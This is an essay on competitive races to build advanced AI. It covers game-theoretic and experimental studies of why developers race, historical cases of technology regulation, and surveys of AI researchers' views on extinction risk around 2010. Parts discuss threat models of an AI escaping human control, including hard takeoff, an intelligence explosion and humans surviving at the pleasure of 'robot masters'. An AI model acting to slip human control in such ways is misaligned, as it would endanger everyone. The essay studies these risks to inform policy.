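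Even in Fudenberg and Koh's hopeful model, firms can end up racing when both would prefer restraint. In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival races regardless loses only about 1.5% of its payoff, but that is enough to make a profit-maximising firm refuse. The leader also keeps racing if safety knowledge has already fallen far behind, because waiting for it to catch up would lower its payoff too much.

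*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares building superintelligence with not building it. If two powers both hold back, nothing changes. If one builds, it may win a prize or destroy everyone. Someone who thinks destruction is nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer a mutual halt once the risk passes 10%, because at that point a 90% chance of the prize balances a 10% chance of a loss nine times as large. If destruction is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Several heads of AI companies have given figures in this range, so by their own estimates a halt should be possible, provided each side can check on the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest alone can lead countries to favour a moratorium if winning brings a small enough advantage.

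These thresholds depend on how much the people in charge want to win. A commenter on the post noted that they might hope superintelligence would save them from their own ageing and death. Someone who believes that would see delay as a risk to their own life, which a table of company profits does not include.

### Races that nobody wants to run

When enough developers compete, they may race to build AGI even if they expect it to leave them worse off. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms rises, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, building AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe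 would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

This helps explain why company heads warn that AI could be disastrous, spend billions on building it and ask governments to regulate it. Both the warning and the request can be sincere, though people often assume otherwise. In the first two-company game, each company would race if left alone but would also vote for a rule binding both, since the rule raises its payoff from 56 to 68.6.

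*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition between developers raises the risk of catastrophe. It models the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule chosen to serve their own joint interests, the period lasts 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%.

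Gan's model does not forecast the 18 months or the 75%. He took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the companies' eagerness to win at the level that would make them race that fast. His comparisons between policies are more informative, though they rest on the same assumptions. Forcing every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting its speed, lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way to that pace.

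### How people behaved in a small-scale race

Models of AI races assume that developers calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed how 338 people played a race game. The participants, recruited online, played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player who developed safely moved one step forward, while one who developed unsafely moved one and a half steps and earned more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had played unsafely might lose everything. The chance of losing everything rose with the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

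The players could see their own risk and their opponent's on the screen, so they didn't need to be persuaded that the risk existed. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people facing a maximum risk of 90% would play more safely than people facing 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict how they played either.

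The opponent's last move was a better predictor of unsafe play. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safely, the odds of switching to unsafe play were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafely. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, the effect in the paper's title, is weaker. That effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed, so both need to be tested again.

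The experiment also left out the most important feature of a global catastrophe, which is that it harms everyone, because an accident cost only the player who had caused it. People might be more careful with everyone's lives than with their own prize money, or less careful if they assume their rival will be reckless anyway. If any finding carries over to AI companies, it is that players who could see the danger on their screens mostly reacted less to it than to each other.

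### "Better us than them"

Belief in the danger can start a race, because some believers will want to build the technology first. These models all leave out that effect, so in them belief at worst fails to stop a race.

When Sam Altman was planning OpenAI in 2015, he wanted it to be both fast and careful. In May he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. In another email that November, which OpenAI later published, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

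In 2016 Musk wrote that Google's AI company DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress. "If they win, it will be really bad news", he said, and he feared that its co-founder Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. By July 2023 Musk and Altman were rivals. Hagy (2023) wrote in Fortune that the two agreed AI could wipe out humanity, and that this was why they were racing each other to build a superintelligence that shared human interests.

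Other developers have the same worry about governments. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). But he also wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". States can reason this way too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

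In the two-company game, the fear that a rival would misuse its victory lowers the value of the rival's win. Care was the better choice when that value was 90. If this fear lowers the value below about 75 for each company, haste becomes the better choice again, whatever the rival does. A campaign that tells developers AI is dangerous could therefore give them a reason to slow down if they conclude that it is dangerous in anyone's hands, or to hurry if they conclude that it is dangerous in their rival's hands.

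The atomic bomb project is a precedent. Emery and colleagues recall that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations. The project went ahead, partly because nobody in Washington knew how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Citing the writer Daniel Ellsberg, they add that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

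The "better us than them" argument has some merit, because if a reckless company is certain to build a dangerous technology, a careful one makes the world safer by building it first. But the careful company also adds competition, which can raise the overall risk. Suppose a single developer would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a newcomer is twice as careful. Competition then makes both cut corners, so the risk is 15% if the old company wins and 7.5% if the newcomer does. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 11.25%, and the newcomer would need more than a two-thirds chance of winning to bring it below the original 10%. Founders nearly always think they are the careful ones, so several can enter on the same argument, each believing it is the safest, when at most one can be right.

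*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise that the race will happen anyway. A developer or country that speeds up because it expects its rivals to race makes them more likely to race. When Altman wrote his email in 2015, only a few groups were seriously trying to build AGI, and the company that resulted, OpenAI, gave every other group a reason to go faster.

### Whether careful leaders can raise the standard

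Defenders of safety-minded companies reply that somebody has to be at the front to show that care is possible. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He calls Anthropic's approach a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as performance.

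The two-company game allows for this. It assumed that a lone hasty company wins 90% of the time, but haste becomes less of an advantage if customers learn to prefer well-tested systems or good engineers refuse to work for a reckless employer. Once the hasty company's chance of winning falls to about 60%, each company does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, even if the risk and the desire to win stay the same. A leading company could help bring this about by teaching customers what good testing looks like, which would be harder for a critic outside the industry.

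Economists give the idea qualified support. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if one company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partially, and he notes that their response depends on how the prize works. Both results concern a company that actually holds back. If a company talks about safety while keeping pace with its rivals, it gives them no reason to slow down.

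A careful company may also influence the law. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* discusses company policies that commit a developer to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. The author expected such policies to make effective regulation more likely, but thought they could not replace it, since not every company would adopt them and few would face proper oversight. On this view, a careful company is useful mainly because legislators can copy its policies.

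OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Askell and colleagues cite, promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, OpenAI was offering to set its enmity towards such a rival to zero. But OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified, and its founders had started the company because they didn't trust the leading developer.

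## The case that rules can come before agreement

In the two-company race, a large enough fine for haste would make both companies careful, and a somewhat larger one would work even on companies that think the danger is imaginary. With the original numbers, a company that accepts the risk gains at most 15.5 by being hasty, so a fine of 16 would stop it. A company that puts the chance of catastrophe at zero expects to gain 24, whatever its rival does, so stopping it takes a fine of 25. If inspectors catch only half of all hasty companies, the fines have to double. On these figures, persuading developers that the risk is real cuts the necessary fine by about a third, so persuasion helps but isn't required.

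Fines require a government, but other outsiders can also put pressure on developers without their agreement. A court can award damages, an insurer can refuse to cover an untested model, and a large customer can refuse to buy one. Someone still has to be convinced that the danger deserves a rule, and people who favour early regulation disagree about who that is.

### Boards, treaties and agencies

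In the book *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner proposed a law requiring scientists in certain fields to submit their projects to a federal board, which would forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. The board could forbid a project even if the scientists thought it was safe. But it would have no power outside the United States, so a forbidden project could move abroad.

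Grant Wilson's proposed treaty would close that gap by obliging states to act on its expert panel's concerns. It would cover AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology, and the panel would include lawyers, officials and representatives of the public as well as scientists. Developers would have to rebut the panel's finding before they could continue. Wilson didn't trust scientists to judge the risks of their own work. He cited the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that a few critics feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Almost all the reports declaring it safe came from scientists at CERN, the laboratory that built it.

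The collider also shows how little a court can do by itself. Opponents sued unsuccessfully to stop it in American, German and Swiss courts and at the European Court of Human Rights. A US appeals court held that the plaintiff had shown only potential adverse consequences, when the law required a credible threat of harm. The collider started up in 2008 and caused no catastrophe, so the judges did no damage by refusing. But a court that applied the same test to AI might have to wait for a disaster before it could act. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues instead that states have an international obligation to regulate AI because it may threaten humanity's existence. Governments would have that duty even if developers did not agree about the risk.

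Other proposals rely on institutions that governments already know how to run. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called on humanity to give up the most dangerous research in biotechnology, computing and nanotechnology. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, responded by arguing for regulating such technologies worldwide through familiar kinds of agencies. This approach is practical because a state that licenses medicines and inspects nuclear plants doesn't have to invent licensing and inspection for AI.

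An article from IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, suggested starting with an international body that would only study the risks. Its model was the UN's climate panel, which helped bring about the climate treaties. That approach requires agreement among experts but not among oil companies. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the world's carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since the panel was founded in 1988.

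### Waiting for an "AGI Sputnik"

A government also needs a reason to adopt one of these schemes. That reason might come from what Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, called an "AGI Sputnik", after the Soviet satellite that startled Americans in 1957. This would be a technical achievement that made it obvious to policymakers and the public that useful human-level AI could arrive fairly soon. Sotala and Yampolskiy inferred that regulation may have to wait for such a moment.

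Goertzel and Pitt, who were building an AGI themselves, thought a ban very unlikely at any time. Before a Sputnik-like achievement, AI would be too useful and too hard to define. Afterwards, its value would be too obvious, and research would move faster than diplomacy. If progress stalled after that achievement, however, they thought states might have time to negotiate a treaty. They also warned that a failed ban could be worse than no ban, because it would shift the work to countries that ignored it and perhaps cared less about safety.

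What happened after the original Sputnik supports them on timing. The United States responded by racing the Soviet Union, and founded NASA within a year. The Outer Space Treaty, which forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit, came ten years after the launch. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may be the nearest thing to an AGI Sputnik so far, and it also set off a rush to build AI before it led to much law.

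Goertzel and Pitt also struggled to find a case of a rich country slowing a technology that was loosely defined, useful in many industries and dangerous only in theory. They didn't think nuclear power counted, because it was clearly defined and had modest benefits and immediate risks. But a safety standard is much less restrictive than a ban, and governments have imposed standards on several industries in which many people doubted the danger.

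### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg, whose own laboratory had planned such an experiment, and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on the riskiest work. The following February about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed on precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976.

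This is the best historical case for convincing developers first. The scientists raised the alarm themselves, and a rule followed in less than two years. But they did not fully agree. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, argued against restrictions at Asilomar. Lawyers there warned the biologists that they could face lawsuits if their lab workers fell ill, which seems to have helped the undecided make up their minds. The guidelines had force because the NIH could withdraw a lab's funding.

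Berg's colleagues relied on public grants and had nothing to sell, so they lost little from a delay except the chance to publish first. AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, and no agency can stop their work by withdrawing a grant. Biology soon ran into the same problem when private companies took up the new methods. The NIH guidelines didn't bind those companies, and Congress debated several bills in 1977 and 1978 without passing any.

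### Car safety, 1966

American carmakers in the early 1960s knew that tens of thousands of people died on the roads each year, but they blamed drivers and roads and denied that car design had much to do with it. They also believed that safety features didn't sell.

Congress first required safety standards in 1964, only for the cars that federal agencies bought. The following year the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused the industry of selling cars it knew to be dangerous. General Motors hired detectives to investigate Nader's private life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September. The first standards for all new cars took effect in 1968 and drew heavily on those written for government purchases.

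The scandal had convinced the public and Congress, and the carmakers had to comply whether or not they were convinced too. But their doubts still mattered, because they could fight each new standard. Regulators first proposed requiring airbags in 1969, and the industry delayed the requirement for about two decades with lawsuits and lobbying. In 1981 the Reagan administration scrapped a rule that would have required either airbags or automatic seat belts. Insurers, who pay for crashes, sued the government, and in 1983 the Supreme Court found that the government had not justified scrapping the rule. Courts were far more useful here than in the collider case because the insurers could appeal to a duty Congress had already written into law.

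AI lacks much of what made car safety easy to regulate. Crashes happened every day, and officials could count the deaths. They could also test a standard by driving a car into a wall, and revise it if it didn't work. After a global catastrophe, regulators may not get the chance to revise a standard. An AI law modeled on the 1966 car safety law would therefore depend on smaller harms that were frequent enough to anger people and similar enough to the catastrophe that rules against them would also prevent it.

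### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1990

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, considered the evidence too weak to act on but promised to stop making CFCs if good evidence showed a threat to health. The United States banned most CFC sprays anyway in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

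DuPont changed its position in stages:

- In September 1986 it came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs.
- In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC use by the end of the century.
- In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts.
- Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.
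- In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to phase them out completely.

So DuPont, the largest producer, accepted some limit before the treaty but rejected the deep cuts it required until six months afterward. Scientific evidence eventually persuaded DuPont, though its interests had already made it easier to persuade. An environmental group had sued the US government to make it regulate CFCs, and DuPont faced possible American rules that would not bind its foreign competitors. It preferred a treaty that bound everyone, much as Halden's directors might. It also expected to sell the substitutes, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

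Of the three cases, the CFC treaty comes closest to what Goertzel and Pitt couldn't find. CFCs were used in several industries, and the danger was still partly a forecast in 1987. But officials could define a CFC exactly, and a small number of companies made nearly all of them. For a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, powerful AI is the whole business, and no one can yet sell a substitute that does the same work without the risk. The treaty's design may be easier to copy than its circumstances. It barred members from buying CFCs from countries that stayed outside, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join. It also let a two-thirds majority of members tighten the limits for everyone, a voting rule Wilson borrowed for his own treaty.

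### How a rule can change minds

DuPont's history suggests that a rule can help produce the agreement that supposedly has to come first. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) distinguishes *extrinsic* measures, which constrain AI researchers or pay them to build beneficial systems even if they don't want to, from *intrinsic* measures, which make them want to. Most earlier proposals were extrinsic. Baum considers intrinsic measures at least as important, partly because people's reaction to a rule can decide whether it works. For example, laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed although the police hardly ever enforce them.

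According to *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Baum also noted that the mere existence of a law can promote obedience. The most ambitious example is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Baum argued that the stigma led even countries that never signed the treaty to produce fewer mines. Yoshua Bengio made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets, saying that treaties and public shaming had worked for landmines even though the United States had not signed (Common Dreams, 2018).

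This is better evidence for shaming than for treaties. The United States refused to sign the mine ban treaty, but it had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, when the campaign against them was just starting. The stigma has also turned out to be weaker than it looked. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared Russia. Fear of a rival's progress could similarly weaken a stigma against dangerous AI.

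A rule can also change minds by changing which opinions serve a company's interests. If some developers deny the risk because they fear a ban, as Yampolskiy suspected, they lose that motive once a rule exists. A company that has paid to comply also wants its rivals to pay. Lee Iacocca lobbied President Nixon against airbags in 1971 as head of Ford. Around 1990, when he was running Chrysler, the company made airbags standard and boasted about them in its advertisements. Iacocca may simply have noticed that safety had begun to sell, but the airbags protected passengers whatever his motive.

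Rules can also turn people against the rules' own goal. Baum's example is a proposed constitutional ban on burning the American flag, which some people think would lead to more flag burning, as a protest against the ban. American regulators provoked a similar reaction with a rule that kept most new cars of the 1974 model year from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated this so much that Congress outlawed the requirement within about a year. Baum worried that calls for draconian surveillance of AI research could cause a similar backlash by making safety itself look like the problem. Paying researchers to be careful can also weaken the motives they already had, and they may stop being careful when the payments end. Baum's paper therefore offers little support for regulating first and ignoring what developers think.

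### Whether outsiders know enough

Outsiders may not know enough to write a good rule. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that while a technology is young, nobody knows which harms to guard against, and by the time they find out, whole industries depend on it and changing it is expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which discusses this dilemma in light of forty years of environmental and safety regulation, adds that an innovation can undermine existing rules by blurring the legal categories they rely on. AI already does this. For example, an official who licenses medical devices may be unsure whether a general chatbot that answers questions about chest pain counts as one.

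One solution is to make developers supply the knowledge. A drug company has to show the regulator that its medicine is safe enough to sell, and Wilson's treaty would likewise put the burden of proof on the developer. Officials would still need enough skill to judge the evidence, and some companies would comply only on paper. But officials who couldn't follow a developer's argument could withhold permission until they did, although this would delay safe products whose developers explained them badly.

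People outside a field have set safety rules for it while its scientists disagreed. In 1976, when Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments and asked a board of residents to study them. The board included a nurse, a structural engineer and a former councillor, but nobody who worked in the field. After listening to scientists on both sides for several months, it recommended letting the research go ahead with a few more precautions than the NIH required. The council made this law in February 1977, and unlike the NIH guidelines, the law covered private companies. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the law can't have done the industry much harm. But the board had the large advantage of starting from guidelines that experts had already written.

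Rules can also come before the knowledge needed to follow them. After the Montreal Protocol made cuts compulsory, its members set up technical panels to find out where and how soon industry could replace CFCs. Companies that used the chemicals sent their engineers because they now needed the answers, and replacing CFCs proved easier than many of them had claimed. A law that required AI developers to prove their systems safe might prompt a similar effort. But chemists in 1987 had a fair idea of what a substitute would look like, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably safe, and a legal deadline won't guarantee that anyone finds out.

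Enforcement is a separate problem. Goertzel and Pitt pointed out that foreign governments can detect a nuclear test from far away but would struggle to discover a secret AGI project, and they concluded that monitoring would be nearly impossible. That now looks too pessimistic, because training a leading model takes a huge data centre full of specialised chips. Very few companies can make these chips, and inspectors could count them. It's harder to tell what the chips are computing, and counting them will stop working if better methods ever let a developer train a dangerous model on a few hundred chips.

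## What AI researchers believed about the risk around 2010

Campaigning to convince AI developers of a danger makes sense only if many of them don't believe in it yet. Around 2010 most AI researchers apparently didn't, though the evidence is thin. It consists of one official panel, three small surveys and a series of email interviews, all from 2009 to 2013. Nobody took a random sample of AI researchers, and most of the questioners had strong views of their own. Burden et al. date the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, to 2012, so most respondents had formed their opinions before deep learning had achieved much.

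### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies. He set up a panel to think about the long-term effects of AI on society, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University, who years later described how opinion in the field had changed. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning, and Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars. The members were among the field's most eminent researchers, but they did not include Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

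The members talked by email and phone for several months, and 19 of them met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. The place was chosen to recall the biologists' meeting there in 1975. But Horvitz and Selman (2009) explained in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the biologists had been dealing with sudden advances, whereas AI researchers were openly somewhat disappointed with the pace of their own field.

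One of the panel's three subgroups considered the fear of losing control of AI. It looked at the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, in which computers design more intelligent computers, which design still more intelligent ones. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about this and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They described such fears mainly as ones the public had picked up from futurists, novels and films. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, and "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm".

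Yet the panel also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce surprises. Some members wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion better, which might show how likely one was. Another subgroup worried that criminals or hostile governments would use AI to write better computer viruses or to spy on people over long periods. It recommended starting defensive research before anyone had evidence of such crimes. So these sceptics supported precautions against dangers that hadn't appeared yet. The verification research they wanted has a similar purpose to today's safety tests, and a person can support it simply because software goes wrong.

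The interim report contains no vote, no probabilities and almost no argument for the "overall comfort" that it proposed to explain to the public. Even if five of 25 members had been worried, a panel could honestly have reported overall scepticism. A member of LessWrong, an online forum where people discussed AI risk, later emailed David McAllester, who had chaired the subgroup, to ask whether anyone had made progress in sharing the rationale for this comfort. McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought it wrong to rule out "an AI chain reaction" within a few decades. He added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen."

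McAllester therefore accepted the step that his colleagues doubted most, and considered it a goal. Horvitz said that expecting a virtual receptionist to lead to a machine that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But when an interviewer asked whether he thought the singularity was ridiculous, he said that the panel had held a mix of views and that he had mixed feelings himself.

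### The people trying to build AGI

In 2009 few AI researchers were trying to build a machine with general intelligence. Some of them met in Washington that March for a conference called AGI-09. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 participants, 17 of whom were actively doing AI research. Six were doctoral students, and one was a patent attorney.

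The survey asked participants to estimate the chance that the first AGI to pass the Turing test, by passing as human in conversation, would lead to a strongly negative outcome for humanity. According to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, participants gave separate estimates for an AGI built by an open-source project, by the US military and by a company seeking profit.

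Goertzel and colleagues wrote that opinions "diverged wildly". They asked 21 people how likely a bad outcome was in three cases, which differed in who built AGI first. Four people put the chance above 60% in all three. Only four gave the same number for each case, so most thought the danger depended partly on who built AGI first. That belief was later one of the reasons for founding OpenAI. Some worried mainly about the AGI itself, and others about the people who would control it.

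The four pessimists made up 19% of the 21 participants, but even if the 21 had been a random sample of a large field, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 5% to 42%. The sample was far from random, since people who go to an AGI conference tend to think that AGI is achievable soon, and the median participant gave even odds that AI would pass the Turing test by 2040. The survey also wasn't anonymous, which may have discouraged some people from admitting that they thought their own field could be disastrous. Four of the 21 weren't active researchers, so it is possible that none of the four pessimists was building AI.

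Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) published the journal version of the survey as *How long until human-level AI?* Its abstract covers timing, technical approaches and funding, but leaves out the question about harm. They did conclude that people should take seriously the prospect of human-level AI in the near term, which was controversial in 2011 even without a claim about danger.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

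Ben Goertzel explained his own view of the danger in an October 2010 blog post, which IEET also published. He was answering people who had read about his AGI project, OpenCog, and told him they hoped it would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody. They had taken this view from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had founded in 2000. Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the institute's claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race".

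Goertzel can't have rejected this out of ignorance. The institute had helped to fund OpenCog, he had held the title of its director of research, and he had at least skimmed everything that Yudkowsky had written on the subject. But he had never found a clear argument for the Scary Idea in one place, so he put one together himself from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
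- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly lose all respect for them.
- Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, in what people called a *hard takeoff*, and humans would have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff will very probably end badly for humans unless it starts from a provably friendly design.

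He found the first premise reasonably plausible, although he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some empathy with it. He agreed much less with the other three. Human values had changed throughout history and seemed to him fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI was obviously as intelligent as a very clever person, and he expected fairly gradual progress towards that point. He had no strong view on how likely a hard takeoff was to turn out well if the AGI seemed friendly but nobody had proved it.

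Yet Goertzel agreed that AGI was an existential risk, and that "in the worst case, AGI could wipe out humanity entirely". He would have counted as convinced on a survey that asked only whether AI might cause a global catastrophe. But he rejected the claim that catastrophe was likely, and the safety standard that the institute's supporters based on it. He doubted that anyone could prove the safety of an AGI that would run on a real computer, so waiting for a proof would mean never building AGI. He thought people would die as a result, because AGI could cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies.

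Instead he wanted to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study how they behaved. People could then decide what to do next, and might even pause if the risks looked too great. This is a good argument against a standard that nobody can meet, but not against a milder one, such as outside testing. It also depends on the early systems being too weak to do much harm, which the institute disputed.

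Goertzel wrote that there was "wide and implicit agreement" among AI researchers and futurists that something like his plan was sensible. He offered no evidence, but his claim fits what other researchers told Alexander Kruel over the next two years.

### Kruel's interviews

Kruel, a LessWrong member with no academic post, emailed researchers to find out how aware they were of the risk. He published the answers between 2011 and 2013, according to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, an index named after his username. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 experts, not all of them in AI. One was the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

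Kruel's wording varied, but he typically asked for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI", which he defined as an AGI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved non-dangerous. The question therefore assumed that somebody would build such a machine, though not everyone answered on that assumption.

| Interviewee | Chance of human extinction from badly done AI |
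|---|---|
| Pat Hayes | "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." |
| Nils Nilsson | 0.01% this century |
| Tim Finin | 0.001, or one in a thousand |
| Brandon Rohrer | Under 1% |
| Peter Gacs | Near 1% |
| Shane Legg | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", within about a year of human-level AI |

AI Impacts concluded that most respondents found extinction implausible, though a few didn't. Michael Dyer thought humans would certainly lose their dominance and would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them.

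Researchers who thought the risk was low did not all have the same doubts. Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do about 80% of human jobs by 2050, and a 90% chance that a human-level AI would make itself vastly superhuman within five years. He accepted the intelligence explosion that the AAAI panel doubted, but still put the risk of extinction at one in ten thousand, without explaining why. He thought terrorists with nuclear weapons were a greater danger this century. Persuading him that the risk was serious would have taken a different argument from the one needed to persuade the panel.

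Most of the researchers Kruel interviewed weren't concerned about extinction, but Legg was. His answer matters more than most of the 37 because in 2010 he had co-founded DeepMind, which became a leading AI company. He told Kruel that nobody had a good estimate of the risk, but that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second. He thought awareness was too low, but feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies and governments might be starting to "secretly panic", which could set off an arms race. TIME later reported that he often raised the risks of AGI with people applying for jobs at DeepMind.

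Legg also shared some of Goertzel's doubts about the institute's demand that safety work come first. When Kruel asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, Legg called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Nobody yet knew how an AGI would work, so he expected any purely abstract analysis of its safety to be very shaky.

The main gap in the interviews is the experts who never answered. Kruel (2011), in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, wrote that most of the experts he had contacted hadn't replied, and that a few had replied but asked him not to publish their answers. Experts might have stayed silent out of contempt for the question, lack of time or worry that a colleague would read the answer. Someone who privately feared a catastrophe had at least as good a reason to keep quiet as someone who thought the question was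 silly.

### The Müller and Bostrom poll

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the largest poll of the period. In late 2012 and the first half of 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people. They asked respondents to assume that machines would at some point be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then had to assign probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

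| Group | Replies | Average chance of "on balance bad" | Average chance of "extremely bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford, December 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 13% | 6% | 19% |
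| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 (29%) | 13% | 8% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 13% | 18% | 31% |

These figures are average probabilities, so the 18% doesn't mean that 18% of experts expect AI to destroy humanity. The 8% among the most-cited authors could mean that all 29 who replied put the chance of disaster at 8%, or that 27 of them said 1% and the other two said 100%. Müller and Bostrom gave only averages for this question. For their questions about dates they also gave medians, which a few extreme answers can't distort.

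The overall figure of 31% for a bad or extremely bad outcome is also less useful than the figures for the separate groups, because two thirds of the replies came from the conferences. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted these, so the participants knew who was asking. The most-cited authors and the Greek researchers mostly didn't know, and their average was about 20%.

The invitation to the most-cited authors said the results would appear in Bostrom's next book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. That title may have attracted people who already saw dangers and put off those who thought the subject was nonsense. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time".

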